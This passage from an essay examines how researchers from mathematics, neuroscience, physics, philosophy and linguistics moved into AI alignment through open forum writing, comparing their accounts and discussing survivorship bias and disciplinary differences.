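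The two groups have since moved closer. Forum researchers began publishing at general machine learning conferences, though they still mostly avoided the specialist language venues. Many language researchers adopted the word "mechanistic", partly because students and funders were interested in it. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making the whole field more popular and thank Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, for discussing the paper. Language researchers lost recognition, but the forums also helped attract people and money to their subject.

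Samuel Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University, moved into alignment and started an alignment group there. He explained at the time that he had first met people from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, because he wanted to donate to charities unrelated to AI. Those contacts, he said, made him aware of the long-term risks of AI.

Before he started the group, Bowman had used the forum to prepare a conventional paper. A month before he planned to submit it to ACL, the main conference in his field, he posted a draft introducing AI risk to language researchers and asked for criticism. Conversations at such conferences had led him to think that most active researchers either did not know the arguments or did not connect them with their work. Before any referee had seen the text, an exchange in the comments led him to promise a clearer explanation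 of when a paper may cite old evidence.

Bowman has also posted results that would have been harder to place in a journal. His "A Small Negative Result on Debate" reported an unsuccessful test of debate, a method in which arguments for opposing answers are meant to help people judge a question. When a second version with counterarguments also failed, he updated the post and linked to a paper accepted by a NeurIPS workshop.

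Bowman wrote that other academics were "increasingly turned off by clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the case for concern. He also expected established researchers to find one alignment contest "fishy" because it combined a large prize, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle. He admitted that a contest he was helping to run raised some of the same concerns. He did not say that posts in particular put his colleagues off, and a bad talk could do the same.

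Bowman now works on safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from his university.

### The accounts side by side

| Researcher and field | First step towards the subject | What open writing made easier | What was harder | Where the work appeared | Stayed in alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murfet, mathematics | A book and some posts with little effect, then Gwern's essay | Taking scaling seriously when colleagues did not | Learning Watanabe's theory | arXiv and LessWrong | Yes, at Timaeus |
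| Shai, neuroscience | ChatGPT | Keeping up, and turning vague worries into questions | Judging AI results without the usual controls | LessWrong and NeurIPS | Yes, at Simplex |
| Riechers, physics | AI news, then a stranger's email | No particular post mentioned | Learning machine learning | LessWrong and NeurIPS | Yes, at Simplex |
| Thornley, philosophy | Not stated | Answering coherence arguments directly | Finding a tractable question that AI researchers cared about | LessWrong and academic papers | Yes |
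| Schwarz, philosophy | Not stated | Publishing his report and getting replies | Following Yudkowsky's decision theory | His own blog | Never entered |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe, language models | Research in their own field | Attracting interest to a shared subject | Finding the forum work, and getting credit for earlier papers | An academic paper | Continued in interpretability |
| Bowman, computational linguistics | Contacts through charitable giving | Getting comments on a draft | Overcoming a bad impression among colleagues | Forum posts, academic papers and a workshop | Yes, at Anthropic |

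Open writing clearly helped draw in Murfet and Shai. But Schwarz found the decision theory hard to follow, and the language researchers whom Saphra and Wiegreffe describe were annoyed when they discovered what the newcomers had been doing. Schwarz was judging a journal submission, though, and the language researchers objected to papers as well as posts, so neither case shows that informal posts alone put academics off.

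Advances in language models did much to draw these researchers to alignment. ChatGPT shocked Shai and unsettled Riechers, and Murfet began to take the danger seriously when he saw GPT-3 learn new tasks from examples in its prompt. Bowman gave the rapid progress of language models as a main reason for his new group. All four might have looked for a way into alignment even if its literature had been in journals, though perhaps later.

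All five who stayed also had help from people. Murfet had his student, Shai and Riechers had Gietelink Oldenziel and two training programmes, Thornley had a fellowship, and Bowman had contacts in effective altruism, so their accounts are not evidence of how far an academic would get with the posts alone. An academic without such contacts can read the same texts for free but has nobody to recommend which ones to read.

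### Who is missing

People who leave a field rarely write about it. The economist in Hadfield-Menell's story apparently gave up after one bad experience on LessWrong, and Hadfield-Menell is the only source for what happened. Suppose 100 academics try to enter alignment and 20 stay. If half of those who stay later tell their story, but only one in 40 of those who leave does, there will be ten accounts of success and two of failure, even though 80 of the 100 left. These numbers are invented, but even a much smaller difference in willingness to write would make success look more common than it is.

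Some people never enter the field at all. A language researcher who hadn't heard of the forums in 2022 could not have complained about them at the time. If Riechers had deleted the email from a stranger, there would be no interview in which he explained why.

The settings of these accounts also favour people who stayed in the field. A podcast about AI safety invites guests who work on AI safety. Shai and Riechers told part of their story again in *A conversation with Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, co-founders of Simplex* (Mahalingam, 2025), published by Astera, one of their funders. This doesn't make their account false, but either setting is unlikely to feature a physicist who tried the same thing for six months and went back to physics.

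Interview studies can have a similar problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of people in the field, sought a variety of opinions and backgrounds but also selected people who were easy to track down. Nobody from MIRI was available. If a study that seeks variety can miss such an influential group, a collection of accounts from whoever happened to write one will miss more.

Some of these accounts also rely on memory, which may be unreliable. Murfet had to ask his interviewer when Bostrom's book and Gwern's essay had come out, and said it was hard to separate his first impression of Yudkowsky from what he now believed. People who have changed careers may remember the text that best fits their story. Shai's and Bowman's comments are better evidence in this respect because they wrote them at the time.

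### Whether discipline explains the differences

Seven accounts are too few to show that entry is easier from one discipline than from another. Even the two philosophers responded differently. Both know decision theory and criticised how forum writers had used it, but Thornley built a research programme on his objection, while Schwarz published his and carried on with his own work.

A more plausible explanation is that the researchers' experiences depended on what their disciplines had already done. Murfet, Shai and Riechers brought mathematical tools that few people on the forums knew. They could contribute something new without first mastering every earlier post, and forum readers had little reason to think the ideas were old. Schwarz and the language researchers came from disciplines that had long worked on the same questions. They could see which papers the newcomers to those questions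 had missed, and they found ideas they already knew under unfamiliar names.

Thornley is a partial exception, since his discipline also had a literature on the question and he used it to enter alignment. The reason may be his temperament, the fellowship, or that he wanted to work on AI and Schwarz had no such plan. The alignment researcher who preferred private talks with neuroscientists to refereed papers also shows that people from similar backgrounds choose different routes.

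Disciplines differ more visibly in what they count as a publication. A NeurIPS paper counts as a full publication in Shai and Riechers's new field, but philosophers usually need journal articles. Bowman's discipline has its own conferences, and the forum researchers preferred other venues, so the two groups stayed apart even after both were publishing formally.

Four of the five who stayed now do their main work outside a university. Murfet left Melbourne, Riechers gave up the route to tenure in Spain, Shai left neuroscience to found Simplex, and Bowman is on leave. Only Thornley, who now has an MIT address, seems to have remained in academia. The people who hire and fund the other four can give weight to a well-received post, so their careers are much less encouraging for an academic who wants to work on alignment and keep a university job.
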